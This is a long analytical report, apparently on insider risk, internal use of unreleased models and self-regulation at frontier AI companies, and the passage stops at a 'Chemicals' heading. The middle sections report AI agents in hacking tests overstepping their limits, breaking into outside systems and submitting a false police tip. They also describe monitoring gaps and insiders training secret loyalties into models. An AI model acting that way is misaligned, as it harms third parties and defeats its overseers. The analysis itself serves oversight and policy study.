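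| Mythos Preview, Anthropic | Contractor, through a vendor's environment | Access reached a restricted model | No sign of access beyond the vendor's environment | Unclear when Anthropic noticed; public after two weeks | Bloomberg, by the group itself |
| Grok, xAI (company's account) | Staff able to edit the instructions | Changes went live without proper review | xAI could restore the old text | Users; on the same day in May | The public, after users had noticed |

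None of the controls prevented these incidents. The useful ones were mostly records, which let a company reconstruct what had happened once it had a reason to look. Google had the evidence against Ding for more than a year and a half before anyone searched for it. Li's case is the only one in which a routine check seems to have uncovered the whole incident.

The methods were also simple: a note-taking application, a thumb-sized recording board, a guessed web address and a skipped review. The incidents show that ordinary insiders could get at valuable things other than model weights without much difficulty. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop this kind of insider, but it is about protecting weights, and nobody in these cases is known to have tried to take any, so the incidents do not show that any of the four companies would fail it.

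In the three cases involving information, the risk rose as the employee prepared to leave. Ding copied the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and Li allegedly took files days before his own resignation. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan made recordings in the month before a one-way flight. Companies often know when an employee's stock vests, when long leave is about to start, or when someone has given notice. Closer monitoring at these times would cost little compared with most of RAND's measures, but it would miss Ding's first year of uploads and would affect many honest people who are changing jobs.

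Five cases are too few to rank the companies. xAI appears twice partly because Grok's mistakes are public and partly because xAI chose to sue. A company with worse monitoring might not appear at all because it failed to detect its incidents.

### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, no company, court or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of weights from a closed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time, whose maker keeps the weights private). The charges against Ding concerned chips and software, OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan took weights, and the Mythos group is known only to have used the model.

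The closest confirmed cases are leaks of model weights that a company had already shared. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted it online about a week later. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of an old model. Both leaks came from people outside the company who had authorised access, and they became known quickly because the weights were on the open internet.

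The record is fairly good evidence that no insider has posted the weights of a leading closed model online, because thousands of people would have downloaded them and the maker could hardly have denied it. It is weaker evidence about theft for private use. A government that obtained the weights would want to keep the theft secret, both to protect its source and to stop the company from improving its defences. Stealing weights also leaves the originals in place, so the company would have to find the copying in its logs. Ding's case shows how long that can take even at a company with a large security team.

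Even a company that discovered a theft might not announce it. OpenAI did not tell the public about the 2023 intrusion into its systems. The five incidents above came out through criminal charges, a lawsuit, users who boasted, and a chatbot's inappropriate public responses. A quiet theft of weights that the company chose to handle internally would produce none of these signs.

The less likely a theft is to become public, the less the lack of a confirmed case should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has secretly stolen the weights of a frontier model. If such a theft had a 90% chance of becoming public, hearing of none would reduce the estimate to about 9%. If it had only a 20% chance, the estimate would fall to about 44%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true rate of detection and disclosure. But 20% seems closer to the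 truth for a theft by a competent state, and at that rate the lack of a confirmed case is almost no evidence that none has happened.

The companies could reasonably reply that the pattern of incidents supports them. Insiders have gone after documents, conversations and access to models, as one would expect if the weights were better guarded than everything else. But the pattern would look the same if know-how were easier to carry and more useful to a new employer. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the controls on weights directly, for example by hiring specialists to attempt a theft with an ordinary engineer's access.

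## Who governs what staff do with unreleased models?

Unlike stealing a model's weights, running an unreleased model with its refusals and filters switched off may be within company rules. Egress limits and encryption do little about this kind of use. Staff may start using the model before the company has finished testing it, and they may run many copies at once. By early April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of autonomous AI agents had reached a scale that traditional access controls and monitoring "weren't built for", according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

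### Who gives permission

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company decides which safeguards a model needs. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. But the procedure is mostly about deployment. A model with a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and only a "Critical" model also needs them during development. The framework therefore does not clearly require safeguards for a High model that researchers only experiment with.

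Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before giving staff access, according to the company document that Delaney and colleagues cite. The review included checks on whether the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous capabilities. Staff then had the model for six weeks before the public announcement, so much of the fuller testing presumably took place while they were already using it.

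Neither company appears to have published who can approve a request to run a model without safeguards, or how many employees can do so. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters in September that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He also thought the safety tests that companies publish might not reflect how they had actually used the models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan seems to have based these views on the companies' own disclosures that summer, the best public evidence on the subject.

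### The test that led to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability went beyond their limits and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) said it had "intentionally not enabled" the safeguards it uses for customers, because the test was meant to measure the most the models could do.

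This is a good reason to switch off refusals and filters, which would have lowered the score, but not to go without monitoring, since a monitor that only alerts a human doesn't stop the model from showing what it can do. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run them on this test. It later estimated that its newer monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

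OpenAI chose where to monitor based on its view of the risk, focusing on staff's everyday use of its best models and on its largest training runs, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That was a defensible way to ration an expensive control, but it meant that a model with few safeguards was in one of the places OpenAI monitored least. A malicious employee could presumably have used the same gap by describing their work as an evaluation.

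In its posts about the incident, OpenAI doesn't name the person or committee that approved the test. According to the posts, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observation was, and the company resumed testing after making repairs. A security alert on 19 July led it to investigate, at least seven weeks after the first observation. Hugging Face had already detected the attack and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

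So the first failure was in communication inside the company. OpenAI says it is now setting clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, the staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is probably the most useful change, because doubtful cases now lead to a pause without anyone having to persuade the researchers first.

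OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the prototype and barred researchers from using it. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said in a separate post that it paused any internal work on its forthcoming Astra model if the work did not meet stricter security requirements. It also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, such as a program that runs code. For Astra, the rule covers every use of the model with tools, including by staff.

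The new rule would help against an employee who used Astra to attack another company. It does not cover an employee who only asks the model questions, such as how to make a weapon, although other monitoring may. The changes also took time to work. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training again, according to Gioino. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal deployment as a separate stage, at which the company tests a model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) and closely monitors its behaviour.

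### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had run without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. They had kept their safety training, so they were not "helpful-only" versions.

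Irregular, an outside evaluation company, ran the test environment. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Whoever approved the tests had therefore approved something different from what ran. Anthropic accepted that either company could have caught the mistake by checking the connections beforehand or monitoring the logs in real time.

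Anthropic did not identify who should have checked, saying it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", in which a review looks for the causes of a failure without assigning personal fault. Engineers have good reason to work this way, because people report mistakes more readily when they do not expect punishment. But a company can say who was responsible for a decision without blaming them, and outsiders cannot judge how well internal approval works without knowing who gives it.

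The first search also missed some records. In August, Anthropic found more tests with internet access while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. One of those tests contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

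Anthropic had been strengthening its internal security since early April. It reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In August it acknowledged that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by outsiders. It had monitored some high-risk tests, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

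It has since added a system that can block an agent's attempt to leave a test environment, and extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of advanced agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections. This promise covers only accidents, which a warning screen would be enough to stop. Stopping a deliberate act requires a control that the employee cannot dismiss.

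Alerts also need someone to act on them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A reviewer who works for the team that wants to keep training may also find it hard to be impartial, though Anthropic does not say this was the cause.

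### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed several more cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. For example, Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw and reached data meant to require payment. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact as minimal.

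In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

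The false tip did little harm, but Anthropic took 72 days to notice it. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic had already published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, so that search either did not include this run or did not bring it to anyone's attention.

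Anthropic sells Haiku 4.5, so the risk from internal use is not confined to unreleased models. Any model can cause trouble if staff give it live internet access and loose instructions and do not monitor it. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
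|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From about 11 July, after warning signs in late May | 19–20 July | By 21 July |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | From 27 July |
| Claude model enters another outside system | January | August | By 9 September |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

Both companies told the people affected fairly quickly once they knew. The long delays came earlier, when the evidence was in records that nobody had examined closely enough, as the evidence against Linwei Ding had been in Google's logs. An employee trying to hide their misuse of a model would probably have gone unnoticed for longer than these agents did, unless they used a system the company monitored.

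### Models that staff think unsafe to release

Internal governance matters more if the strongest models never leave the company. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most powerful models can be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said that both companies have models far more capable than their public ones, and that these unreleased models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

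Some people at the companies think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models. People there are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety or no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had already accepted delays in training a recent model so it could improve security.

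The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not say how many employees share their view, so "many" could mean a vocal minority. Two dozen sources is still a large number for a report of this kind, and neither company's published reply disputes the main claim. Anthropic's answer is right on the central point. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals who would have bought access, but the staff who test and use it can still make mistakes with it or misuse it. If the sources are right that the companies cannot reliably control these models, restricting them to internal use would put most of the remaining risk inside the companies, where outsiders can see least.

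Staff get a great deal of value from unreleased models, so companies are unlikely to lock them away. A company with a model that can help with difficult research will want its researchers to use it as widely as possible, whatever it decides about customers.

### Could a few people use these models to gain power?

A few executives or engineers with sole access to a very capable model might use it to gain illegitimate power, meaning unaccountable power taken through force, deception or sabotage. Anthropic's security recommendations cover even the chief executive, so the company evidently thinks danger could come from a company's leaders.

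People who abuse power usually need a lot of help. A leader who wanted to hack a regulator or rig an election would have to recruit skilled people, any of whom could refuse, resign or call a journalist. An AI model that could do the work of a large team would remove much of this check. A model with safety training might still refuse, but a helpful-only version, which lacks that training, would not. An executive may be able to authorise their own access to such a version.

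Rather than openly seize government, an insider could steal compromising information about officials, run a covert persuasion campaign, or train a secret loyalty into a model that governments and companies later adopt. The last seems the most worrying because customers would install the model themselves, and the insider would have little more to do after training it.

One objection is that a capable model does not by itself give a company power over a state. Even with a model that finds software flaws, a company that attacked a state would face police, soldiers and the legal authority to cut off its electricity. This makes an outright coup by a handful of engineers hard to picture with anything like today's models. The objection is weaker for blackmail, fraud or a secret loyalty, because these depend on going unnoticed.

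Rival companies are another check on insiders. If several companies have models of similar strength, one company's insiders cannot easily overpower everyone else, and the other companies' models can help find and repair any damage. This check works only while the leading company's advantage stays small. A lead of a few months might give insiders enough time to do harm, given that OpenAI's agents took only days to get from a restarted test into another company's systems.

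The most practical objection is that colleagues would notice someone running thousands of copies of a model, since this uses expensive computing power that other people schedule and pay for. This objection is weaker because the companies took weeks or months to find out what their own agents had done in tests that they had no reason to hide from staff.

Letting fewer people use an unreleased model makes theft and careless leaks less likely, but it gives more power to those who keep access and leaves fewer colleagues to see what they do. Companies can better avoid this problem by requiring a second person's approval and keeping logs that no executive can switch off.

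No public case comes close to what the argument describes. The unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions were crude, and users spotted them quickly. The argument therefore rests mainly on what future models may be able to do, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely that is. But the proposed controls would also catch ordinary misuse by employees, so a company has good reason to adopt them even if it thinks the extreme scenario is unlikely.

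### A proposal for risk reports

Three months before the Hugging Face breach, Delaney and colleagues proposed that companies give regulators regular reports on the risks of internal use. They designed the reports to fit laws in California, New York and the European Union, but to include more about insiders than companies now provide. Each report would contain a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company's internal use of a model is acceptably safe. It would cover AI systems that misbehave separately from employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with a model.

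The company would have to address an insider's means, motive and opportunity for both dangers. For means, it would compare the model with public ones and say whether the model refuses harmful requests from authorised staff. For motive, it would describe its vetting, list breaches of security rules, and say how many people it had flagged as a concern, as far as employment and privacy law allow.

The most useful facts would be in the section on opportunity. The company would report roughly how many employees and contractors can send requests to a model, retrain it or access its weights, and how many can use versions with reduced safety filters. It would say whether it logs every interaction and searches the logs for unusual behaviour. It would also report the results of simulated attacks, including some that simulate an insider backed by a foreign intelligence service. The headcounts would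 be easy to produce and to compare between companies, and a regulator could ask the company to explain a sudden rise.

The scheme would cover any model that posed a higher risk than anything the company had released, because it was more capable, had fewer safeguards, or had been trained in a new way that made its behaviour harder to predict. The missing safeguards on the prototype in the Hugging Face breach would have been enough to include it. The company would update its safety case within 14 days if the risk rose or a serious unforeseen incident occurred, and would otherwise report every three months.

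Fourteen days is a long time compared with how quickly that incident unfolded, so a report might well have arrived after the break-in. Preparing one could have helped more, because the proposal asks companies to state which monitoring systems they have, what these look for and how often they run. Someone at OpenAI accountable for the hacking tests would have had to write down that the monitors did not cover them.

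Companies would give the regulator details of their insider controls in a confidential annex, because a malicious employee could use them to get around the controls. Companies would also have to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and explain any evidence they left out. These rules would make a one-sided report harder to write, but Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator would still need enough expertise to recognise one.

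The proposal is weakest on executives. Its list of evidence on insiders has no separate item for them, and the company compiles the figures itself. An executive who had arranged unrecorded access to a helpful-only model could also keep themselves out of the headcount.

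## Do companies have enough reason to pay for security?

Controls on insiders cost money, and most also slow researchers down. A company will adopt them without outside pressure if it expects to lose more from a theft than it would spend preventing one. That calculation leaves out harm to everyone else, which economists call an external cost. Supporters of self-regulation think a company's own losses are large enough to make it careful anyway. Critics think most of the damage from a stolen model would fall on people who have no say in the company's security budget.

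### What a theft would cost the company

Toner called model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The owner could lose far more from a theft than the model cost to train. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz's commentary on its share-offering prospectus, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), and most of that presumably came from a handful of models.

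Investors also have reason to care about security. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says an AI failure could hurt shareholders through legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers. The analyst was discussing AI agents that misbehave, but an employee who stole a model could cause the same kinds of damage.

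Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*, which cites the prospectus. This delay is the best evidence that these incentives work, since nothing in that account suggests that a regulator asked for it.

A month's delay is expensive for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Its revenue rose 45% over three months, or about 13% a month. If the delay had pushed all of that growth back by a month, a quarter like the third would have brought in about $14.8 billion, $2 billion less than the third quarter actually did. The true cost was surely smaller, since much of the growth did not depend on one new model. But the estimate suggests that security may cost a leading company more through delays than through equipment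 and salaries.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a control costs a company $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance that someone steals its best model from 10% to 4%. A theft would cost the company $3 billion and everyone else $20 billion, for instance because the thief uses the model for cyberattacks.

The control lowers the chance of theft by 6 percentage points, so it saves the company an average of 6% of $3 billion, or $180 million a year. It costs $300 million a year, so a company that counts only its own losses would not buy it. The control would also save other people an average of 6% of $20 billion, or $1.2 billion a year. Society as a whole would save $1.38 billion a year, or $1.08 billion after paying for the control.

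The company doesn't need to bear the whole outside loss before it changes its mind. If it bears a share *s*, through lawsuits, fines or insurance premiums, it will buy the control when

0.06 × ($3 billion + *s* × $20 billion) > $300 million.

This is true once *s* is more than 0.1. A law that made the company pay for slightly more than a tenth of the harm to others would be enough, and the company could still choose its own controls.

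The company would also buy the control without any law if its own loss were more than $5 billion. That is about 27 days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so a supporter of self-regulation could reasonably say that $3 billion is too low an estimate of the loss. The control's annual cost is less than half a percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

How much the company loses also depends on who steals the weights. If an employee posted them online, anyone could run the model without paying, and the company might lose much more than $5 billion. If a foreign intelligence service took a copy for its own use, the theft would barely reduce the company's sales, and the company might never find out. The company therefore has the weakest incentive to guard against state-backed insiders, whom RAND's SL4 and SL5 address and Anthropic leaves out of ASL-3.

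### What the example leaves out

Three changes to the assumptions show how much depends on things the simple version ignores.

| Assumption | Company saves per year | Company pays per year | Everyone saves per year, company included | Share of outside loss at which the company buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | $180 million | $300 million | $1.38 billion | 10% |
| Only a fifth of thefts become public | $84 million | $300 million | $1.28 billion | 18% |
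| Slower research sends $500 million of sales to rivals | $180 million | $800 million | $1.38 billion | 52% |
| Half of the thieves it stops rob a similar rival instead | $180 million | $300 million | $690 million | 10% |

In the row on publicity, $2 billion of the company's $3 billion loss is assumed to come from customers and investors, who react only if they hear about the theft. A company that expects to keep a theft secret therefore has less reason to prevent it.

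Competition matters more, because when sales move to a rival the company loses them but the rival gains them, so society loses nothing. The control is as worthwhile for society as before, but the company won't buy it unless the company bears more than half of the outside loss. If every rival had to adopt the control too, most of those sales would stay where they were and that share would fall back towards a tenth. Anthropic gives much the same reason for not adopting its strictest recommendations on its own.

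The last row is the most awkward for advocates of strict security at a single company. If several companies have similar models, a thief can target the one with the weakest protection, so good security at the others achieves less.

The example also treats the chance of theft as known, when nobody can measure it to within a few percentage points. It ignores a control's other benefits, such as making it harder to tamper with a model, and its other drawbacks, such as delaying a useful medical product. And it assumes the company could pay. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and could cover its share of a $20 billion loss, but some of the harms the company describes would be far larger.

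Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If so, even full legal liability would give a company too little reason to prevent such an incident, because nobody can collect more than the company and its insurers have. Lawyers write risk statements to protect a company from later lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast, but Anthropic has still told its investors that losses to outsiders could exceed what it could repay.

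### What customers and shareholders can see

A business choosing between two models can quickly compare their quality and price, but it has no way to tell whether 20 people or 400 could copy the weights. A company that spends more on security therefore can't easily charge more for it. Large customers can include questions about security in their contracts, but they usually care most about their own data, since a bank's chatbot, for example, would keep working even if the supplier's model weights were stolen.

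Pressure from customers may therefore protect customer data more than it protects weights or research secrets. For example, OpenAI's executives decided in 2023 not to disclose an intrusion, partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

The third quarter of 2026 was a rough test of whether buyers punish security failures. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed its own, smaller incidents at the end of the month. Anthropic then struggled relative to OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz. He mainly blames the practical quality of Anthropic's models, several of which people disliked, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. This doesn't suggest that customers left OpenAI because of the larger breach. But both companies had incidents, and neither had its model weights stolen. Customers might react more strongly to a theft.

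Anthropic's shareholders can do little besides sell their shares. Mowshowitz expects a special class of share to let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Investors could not replace managers who neglected security, but they have some influence because a falling share price would hurt the founders and staff who own stock.

Officials reacted more visibly than the market did. Within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*. A company that strengthens its security to avoid lawsuits or new rules is acting only partly by choice. If companies were confident that the government would never step in, they would lose some of the incentive that supporters of self-regulation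 point to.

### Speed against security

Will DePue described the competition in the table from the inside when he said that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". According to AsiaOne, he added that moving fast matters more to them than being secure, "even from our greatest national adversaries". Theft by those adversaries would cost a company the least in lost sales, so his account fits the theory well. But DePue was a researcher, not one of the leaders whose priorities he was describing, and Anthropic's month-long delay shows that at least one company has given up some speed.

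Toner blamed the same pressure for the summer's incidents at both companies. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they were moving so fast that they were "not taking the time to do things well".

Anthropic's prospectus gives both sides some support. In it, the company warns that security and safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue, EconoTimes reports. The company also says that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company concedes that its existing safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are "incomplete" and that people have got around them.

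Other parts of the filing help explain why slowing down is hard. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails. On that view, a control that takes up researchers' time delays this year's product and every later model that the research would have improved. He thinks the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That may be partly because a company trying to sell shares has little reason to advertise how much growth it would give up.

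The evidence from disclosed staffing and spending is mixed. OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic began its security push in April, months before it learned of its own incidents. Neither company appears to publish an annual security budget, and normal spending is hard to infer from a burst of effort.

OpenAI also pays for outside research. Its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says the company's grant programme had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 projects in two years. The examples it gives are research on hidden instructions that hijack a model, secure code generation and automated defence against hackers. This work is useful and no law required it, but none of the examples is mainly about a company's own staff. Published research also makes a company look responsible in a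 way that a stricter rule on copying weights does not.

### Who knows the systems best?

Supporters of self-regulation have good reason to say that companies understand their own systems better than a regulator could. A security team knows which tools researchers use, where copies of the weights are and which restrictions would stop a training run. An official working from a standard list might demand an expensive control in the wrong place.

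Companies that know their systems well have not always judged the danger well, though. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that the company underestimated its models' hacking skills (The Next Web, *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*). Some specialists told The Philadelphia Inquirer that basic steps, such as watching the summer's tests more closely and running them on machines with no outside connection, could have stopped the agents or given early warning. Companies knew about these measures and had the staff to apply them.

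Companies also know more than outsiders partly because they choose to withhold information. Toner told the Senate that companies share information about AI progress with the government when and how they find it convenient. She would require them to disclose test results, how they use AI internally, and why they think their risk management is good enough. She argues that this information overlaps little with the trade secrets a rival would want, so disclosing it need not damage competitiveness.

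This is a good answer for most of what she lists. It works less well for the details of insider controls, which a regulator could receive in confidence but would then have to protect from its own insiders.

### Toner and McCauley's case against self-governance

The best-known argument that companies cannot be left to govern themselves comes from Toner and Tasha McCauley, who tried to do so as members of OpenAI's board. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business and had a mission to benefit humanity. In theory, the board could have made the company consider harm to outsiders even at the expense of profit.

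Toner and McCauley (2024) argued in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* that profit pressure was too strong for self-governance to protect the public, even at a company with an unusual structure designed for that purpose. If it failed there, they had little reason to expect it to work at an ordinary company. They thought AI could benefit everyone only if governments began to build effective regulation, which is needed "to tame market forces", in the words of the essay's summary line. Lawfare also took the turmoil on OpenAI's board as a sign of the shortcomings of self-regulation.

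The argument is strong because it starts with a favourable case for self-governance. But it is only one case, and the authors were on the losing side. Toner resigned after supporting the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, so a critic could say that the board handled the dispute badly and that a better board might have succeeded. The essay is also about governance in general, not access to weights. The nuclear power, chemical and aviation industries have much longer records of policing themselves.

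The companies partly agree with Toner and McCauley. Anthropic said after the summer's incidents that the field needs "stronger, shared standards" for test environments. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed a letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to find a way to slow AI if progress becomes too rapid. An OpenAI spokesperson called protecting the company's technology "a responsibility we take seriously and a matter of national importance". That description is accurate, and it suggests that the nation has a stake in a decision OpenAI mostly makes alone.

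Opponents of binding rules argue that regulation could slow innovation. Pistor (2024) describes how the technology industry lobbied against a Californian bill that would have held developers accountable for harms such as weapons of mass destruction or damage of at least $500 million. She quotes a *Financial Times* editorial warning that new rules could hold back innovations that diagnose diseases or speed up research. Pistor objects that this treats lost opportunities as worse than any harm AI might do.

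In *The China Clause*, Zhou (2026) writes that Anthropic's filing raises a related concern: stricter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places move faster. This is a serious argument against rules that delay products, but a weaker one against rules meant to prevent theft, because a foreign competitor that can steal an American model gains more from poor security than from a slower American company. Toner similarly testified that anyone who thinks it vital for US companies to lead should want to protect them against every way rivals could take their technology.

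### Rules that turn into checklists

A more practical objection is that fixed rules become checklists. A regulator lists the controls that seem sensible that year, and the company assigns people to document that it has them. Attackers then look for something the list does not cover, while the security team spends its time gathering evidence for inspectors. The pace of AI development makes this worse. *The AI power paradox* argues that AI is so complex and advances so quickly that governments will find it nearly impossible to write useful rules in time, although it concludes that they need to catch up rather than stay out.

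Toner warns that focusing too narrowly on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one, could take resources away from other threats, including insiders. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts for distillation. A law aimed only at this practice might look like a strong response and still take resources away from those other threats.

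A company could satisfy a rule on insiders without stopping any of them. A manager could approve every request to copy the weights without reading it, and the records would still show two signatures each time. The company could also meet a cap on formal access without fixing the kind of flaw William Saunders described at OpenAI.

The objection is weaker for basic controls. A list of minimum requirements would have covered the guessable web address, the unblocked uploads and the unreviewed changes in the known incidents. Companies with large security teams had left these gaps open, so it is hard to argue that such a list would have distracted them from something more important.

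A government can also regulate security without prescribing specific controls. It could require a company to show that hired specialists with an ordinary engineer's access cannot steal the model weights, or it could make the company pay part of the losses a theft causes to others. Both approaches would leave the security team free to change its methods as attackers change theirs. However, a company could hire undemanding testers, and it would pay for a theft only if someone discovered it.

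## How well have other industries policed themselves?

Companies in nuclear power, chemicals, aircraft manufacturing and card payments have written their own safety or security rules, or checked their own compliance with rules written by others. Only the nuclear scheme has a strong reputation, and it had the backing of a regulator that could shut down a plant. In the other three industries, companies could satisfy the people checking them and still cause serious harm.

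### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO is a non-profit funded by its members' dues, and every US utility that runs a reactor belongs to it. It writes operating standards, accredits training and inspects plants. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that INPO inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months.

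INPO's inspection teams include staff from other utilities, who know from experience how a well-run plant works. Ellis (2015) reports in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* that after an inspection, INPO gives the plant a numerical grade, which it keeps from the public, and follows up on the problems it found. Other companies put pressure on the plant's management, and a poor grade can raise the plant's insurance costs. The blogger Devanney goes further, saying a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, because US law makes the plants insure one another.

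The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, inspects plants separately from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the NRC has twice been shown INPO's assessment of a plant by INPO itself, and that it ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The paper cites Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO and called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could usually rely on persuasion because everyone knew the NRC could intervene.

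Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), concluded that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful in the US nuclear industry. The title refers to the risk that a bad accident at one plant could turn the public against every nuclear company. Ellis's figures show US reactors available to generate about 91% of their maximum output from 2007 to 2014. However, every nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so there are no non-members to compare them with, and some of the improvement may be due to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or to the profits from a reliable plant. Ellis is a former head of INPO, although he says that self-regulation is "not sufficient".

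In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The document cites the industry's improved performance as a reason for the cut. If plants stay safe, the case for INPO will be stronger than it is today, because they will have done so with less NRC inspection.

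### Chemicals

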